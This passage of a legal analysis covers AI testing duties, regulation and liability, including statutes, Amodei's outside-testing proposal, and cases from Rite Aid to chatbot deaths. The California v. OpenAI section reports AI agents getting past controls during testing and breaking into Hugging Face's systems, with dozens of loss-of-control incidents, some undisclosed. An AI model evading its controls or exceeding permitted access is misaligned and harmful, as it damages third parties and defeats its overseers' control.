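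New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on a published framework, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

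| Law | Does it require testing? | Who sets the pass mark? | Must an outsider test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, before sale | The developer, with standards to follow | Only for some biometrics and products |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | The developer | Usually, for signatories of the Code |
| California, SB 53 | The developer must publish and follow its own policy | The developer | No, but it must disclose their role |
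| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | The developer | No, but it must disclose their role |

The lack of numerical pass marks is the least encouraging feature of these laws. It is defensible for general-purpose models, because nobody yet knows how to convert a score on a biology test into a probability of disaster, and a number in a statute might soon be out of date. It is harder to defend for hiring or credit software, where people have measured error rates for decades.

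### Proposals for mandatory outside testing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed federal legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements, including testing and auditing. The main demand is for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security.

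The government could block a release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block training or internal use, which neither state law allows. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei argues that voluntary action by most companies is not enough, because one careless company could put everyone at risk.

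This would be much closer to the FDA's review of medical devices than to California's law. It would also need an agreed idea of what good evidence looks like, which the FDA has and AI regulators lack. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. With only a process, a company would still not know how dangerous a model is allowed to be. If American judges treated such decisions as they treated the FDA's in *Cytori*, they would mostly defer to the agency on the science.

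The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, creates no duty that a court could enforce. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory that tests nothing can say that testing was not appropriate. The Next Web reported that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration may still be useful if it gets governments to agree on methods.

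A federal law is not close. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### The objection of regulatory capture

Critics of these proposals worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race between companies is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Writing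 from the right, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse the company of regulatory capture.

The usual worry is that expensive tests keep out small competitors. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice a $5 million bill for outside evaluations, but a start-up with $10 million could not afford it. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does with its revenue limit. An exempt company could still build a dangerous model, but the cost of training has so far made this less likely than it sounds.

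It is harder to keep the largest companies from influencing the tests themselves. They employ many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models, and a regulator without its own experts may adopt whatever methods the companies already use. A licensed tester that depends on developers for its fees also has a reason not to fail them, which is an old complaint about Europe's notified bodies. Amodei's plan allows testing by government agencies, which would avoid this conflict of interest if Congress paid for enough staff. If licensed testers do the work, a regulator could assign them, collect the fee from the developer and publish the methods, so that developers could not choose a lenient tester.

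These are reasons to be careful about who writes and runs the tests, but they do not show that the tests are unnecessary. Without a law, each company would have even more control, because it would choose its own tests and decide whether to run them at all.

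## Lawsuits over inadequate testing

Regulators enforce most of the testing duties in AI statutes, so a person injured by an AI system usually has to rely on older law. In the United States, that person can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and government lawyers can also sue over unfair trade practices. None of these laws lists the tests a company must run. Whether a company's failure to run a test helps the claimant depends largely on the kind of claim.

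### Why failure to test is seldom a claim of its own

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Product liability focuses on the product instead. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* quotes an influential summary of American law that recognises three kinds of defect: a departure from the product's intended design, a design whose foreseeable risks a reasonable alternative would have reduced, and inadequate warnings. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so suits against developers mostly concern design and warnings.

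Failure to test is not on that list. Bexis (2010), a pseudonymous blogger on the defence side of drug and device cases, collected dozens of rulings that refused to treat it as a separate claim. The collection leaves out cases that went the other way, but the reasoning in it is consistent. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal judge in Minnesota reasoned that companies test products to find dangers so that they can change the design or warn people. On this reasoning, skipping a test harms nobody if the product is well designed, well made and has proper warnings, and otherwise the claimant can already sue over the defect.

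A court can dismiss a claim for failure to test but still allow evidence about testing to support other claims. Erica Schulze, who said that a pelvic mesh implant had injured her, sued its makers for failing to test it, among other things. In a *Memorandum Decision and Order* of April 2023, Judge Dale Kimball of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed that part of her claim, but said she could use evidence about testing to show that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate.

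Some courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. Authorities are split on whether Texas recognises a separate claim for inadequate testing (Yeary, 2023). *Avoiding product liability claims* describes a federal appeal court that held a manufacturer liable for doing only a visual inspection and spot checks. It adds that most courts have found manufacturers liable where the court could identify another test that would have exposed the defect.

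### What the test would have revealed

Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975 and developed lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. She and her husband sued the implants' manufacturer. At the second of two trials, nine of the twelve jurors thought the company had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants. Only eight thought this had caused her injuries, one vote short of what California requires.

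The trial judge then gave judgment for the company, and an appeal court agreed. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Reardon (1999) explained that the two juries had already cleared the company over design, manufacture and warnings, which left the testing claim without a basis. Valentine's lawyers argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers nobody knew about at the time, but Reardon refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

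The result was probably right on the facts. By the second trial, there were more than 30 controlled studies of women with implants, and none had found a statistically significant risk of disease elsewhere in the body. But often nobody does the missing research later, and then the rule favours a company that knows little about its own product. Public bodies lost in *Bridges* and *Ewert* because they had not inquired, but in a product liability case, a company's failure to inquire can defeat the injured person's claim, because that person has to prove what the inquiry would have found.

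The claimant must identify a test that the company could reasonably have run and show that it would have revealed the danger. She must also show that a careful company would then have changed the product or its warnings, and that the change would have prevented her injury. In *Lindquist v. Ayerst Laboratories* (1980), a case about an anaesthetic, the Kansas Supreme Court held that a claimant could not succeed without showing that more tests would have been effective.

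In lawsuits over AI, much depends on the size of the test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about self-harm. A test of 1,000 such conversations would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so a company that skipped this test could argue that running it would have made no difference. A test of 30,000 conversations would have about a 95% chance. The claimant would need an expert to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have run the larger test.

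If the developer has kept the old model, a claimant can ask the court to let an expert run the missing test on it, whereas nobody can go back and study patients in 1975. Developers retire models quickly, so the claimant's lawyers should ask early for the company to preserve the model and its settings.

In a law review article on medical devices, Horvath argues that lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to pay for research into risks, and that courts are weakening this incentive. He blames their treatment of "comment k", a 60-year-old passage that shields some manufacturers from liability. A rule that leaves claimants to guess what missing tests would have shown weakens the incentive further.

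### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Government agencies can avoid some of these difficulties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does not have to trace a particular person's injury to a missing test. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

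In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that, according to FTC records, had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops. The system looked for people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, using a database of at least tens of thousands of them. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it. The company used two suppliers in turn, and did not ask the first for test results or obtain any from the second. The first supplier's contract expressly disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops, but according to the FTC it did not measure false alerts there and never checked whether errors varied with race or sex.

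The company also had little chance of learning from experience, because staff failed to record the outcomes of about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, although they were supposed to record them all. Even without those records, the alerts should have worried the company. According to the complaint, one photograph that staff added in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair".

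The FTC has only indirect evidence that the software itself was biased. It alleges that alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and that low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. But nobody seems to have counted how many people of each race entered the shops, so the false positive rates are unknown.

The evidence about location is stronger. White people were the largest group in the areas surrounding roughly 80% of Rite Aid's shops, but only 40% of the shops with facial recognition. Shops in other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it. Even software with equal error rates for everyone would have exposed people in those areas to more false accusations.

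The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Before using any other biometric surveillance system, and every year afterwards, the company must test it on people who have consented, under conditions that closely replicate real use. The company must check the results against independent evidence, such as identity documents, and measure any statistically significant variation by race, sex, age or disability. It may not use the system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate.

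These terms are much more detailed than anything in *Bridges*, and PC Edgell's count of alerts would not satisfy them. But they set no maximum error rate, and they refer only to statistically significant variation, which a small test may fail to detect. The requirement for scientific evidence might fill that gap, though it concerns accuracy in general.

No court tried the facts. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The company said it disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and that its use of the technology was a limited pilot that had already ended, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use* (2023). Retail Dive reported that the settlement did not include a fine. Rite Aid closed its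 last shops in 2025, so it will remain unknown how well the testing terms would have worked.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Families suing chatbot developers over a death must prove what caused it, not just that injury was likely. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. The company argued that free speech rights protected the chatbot's output.

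In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. She treated the company's app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined to hold at that stage that its output was speech. She was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company and Google, which she had also sued, so no jury heard the evidence.

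In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week so that it could release the model in May 2024, ahead of a Google launch.

OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, it said he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, had got around its safeguards and had broken its terms of use. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI cut the testing short, or whether that contributed to his death.

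Even if the Raines prove that the tests took only a week, they will have to show what longer ones would have found. Their best evidence may be a statement OpenAI published the day they sued, acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers might find that weakness by simulating weeks of conversation, but would miss it by sending one message at a time. OpenAI may answer that nobody knew of the problem in May 2024. A jury would then have to decide whether a careful developer would have looked for it.

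Many similar suits have followed. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and unfair trade practices. The complaint accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety and ignoring experts' warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight states share lawyers and their complaints share long passages, so the number of suits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

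Developers are likely to dispute whether they could have foreseen what a particular user would do. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tests can weaken this defence, because a developer whose own tests revealed a danger cannot easily call it unforeseeable. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing. Courts can reduce the problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have found out, as negligence law generally does.

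### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case is unusual because the harm came from the testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

California's complaint against OpenAI describes an attack by about 700 AI agents that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. OpenAI allegedly told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

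OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got past controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is about whether the company was careless and whether it deceived anyone. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri added that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

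American courts do not always accept an industry's habits as the standard of care, so the argument that everyone has the same problem has some force but may not succeed. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied them. California has not sued for negligence, but a judge could reason similarly when deciding whether a practice is unfair.

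The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI.

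The total could be much larger if the judge counted every misleading statement separately. California used the same law against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties because the company had misled doctors and patients about the risks. Schulze, the patient in Utah, could not sue a Johnson & Johnson company separately for failing to test such a product, but a state can obtain a large penalty for misleading statements about one without proving that a missing test injured anyone.

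The nuisance claim is less certain. A California appeals court accepted such a claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021 because it thought product liability law should deal with dangerous products. The claim appeals to the state because a judge can order a company to remove a danger before it hurts more people.

Bonta had been more positive about OpenAI a year earlier, when he said he was "encouraged" by the company's response to a suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The new case has barely begun, and no judge appears to have ruled on any part of it by early December.

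### Whether official approval protects a manufacturer

In most American states, a company can use its compliance with safety regulations as evidence that its product was not defective, but a jury may still find that it was. Medical devices are a partial exception because a 1976 federal statute prevents states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The US Supreme Court has twice ruled on what this means for injured patients.

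| | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Pacemaker lead | Balloon catheter for opening arteries |
| Route to market | 510(k) comparison with an existing device | Premarket approval |
| Average FDA review on that route | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Could the patient sue over design? | Yes | No |

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, and she blamed the lead, the wire that carries signals to the heart. The FDA had compared the lead with older ones and allowed its maker, Medtronic, to sell it. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's comparison addressed whether the lead was equivalent to older ones, not whether it was safe. The FDA had not required Medtronic to use that design, so a jury could find the design negligent without contradicting any federal requirement.

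Charles Riegel's catheter burst during an operation in 1996, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In Riegel v. Medtronic, the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that federal law barred their main claims, including one for negligent testing. The FDA had examined the evidence on the catheter's safety before approving it, and Medtronic could not make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. A verdict that the company should have designed the catheter differently would therefore have added to the federal requirements, which the statute did not allow.

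The difference in hours helped show that these were two different kinds of review, but the legal question was whether the FDA had set requirements for the particular device, not how long its staff had spent on it. Under the reasoning in *Riegel*, a manufacturer would have little protection if an agency studied its product for months and then imposed no conditions.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it helped, while the FDA considers both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, thought Congress had passed the statute to protect patients from dangerous devices and had not meant to take away their right to sue. Scalia's argument is strongest when the agency has good evidence and weaker when a danger emerges only after approval, because the company may then know more than the FDA.

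Most AI devices reached the market through a 510(k), so *Lohr* leaves their developers open to lawsuits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether similar lawsuits can proceed against the developer of a device like IDx-DR, which came through the De Novo route with special controls that the FDA wrote for its type. Even full approval does not protect a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's requirements. A patient might therefore be able to sue if a developer released a retrained model without running the test in its authorised change control plan. General chatbots do not go through FDA review, so their developers cannot use that review as a defence.

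### What an outside certifier must check

In Europe, notified bodies do much of the checking before sale, and an injured patient may also try to sue them. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008 made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had secretly used industrial silicone. She had them removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed the company's quality system. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had not inspected the company's business records or the implants. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

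In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to act with due diligence, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a careless certifier. Four months later, Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had had no reason to suspect a problem.

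The High Court reasoned similarly when it first dismissed Bridges's claim, and the approach has the same weakness here, because a dishonest manufacturer will try not to arouse suspicion. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. By analogy with *Schmitt*, a court might also require an outside body acting under the AI Act to run its own tests if, for example, a developer's results for one ethnic group were missing without explanation.

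### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Claimants in the EU will soon find it easier to prove that software was defective. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, but excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

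A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible.

The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

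- The developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the evidence is so technical that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

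Suppose an AI system misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated. If the developer hides its test results, the patient can rely on the first presumption. If the developer never tested the system, it has no results to disclose, so that presumption may not apply. The patient could instead argue that the developer broke the AI Act's requirement to test high-risk systems, which would support the second presumption. No court has yet decided whether failing to test counts as such a breach, and the AI Act's testing rules for medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

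The directive also differs from *Valentine* on who must prove what testing could have found. In that California case, Valentine's husband had to show what the missing tests would have found. Under the directive, a developer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew, so a company that skipped an available test cannot rely on its own ignorance.

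Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and if a state is late, a claimant cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring model will have to use other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI claims, including discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.
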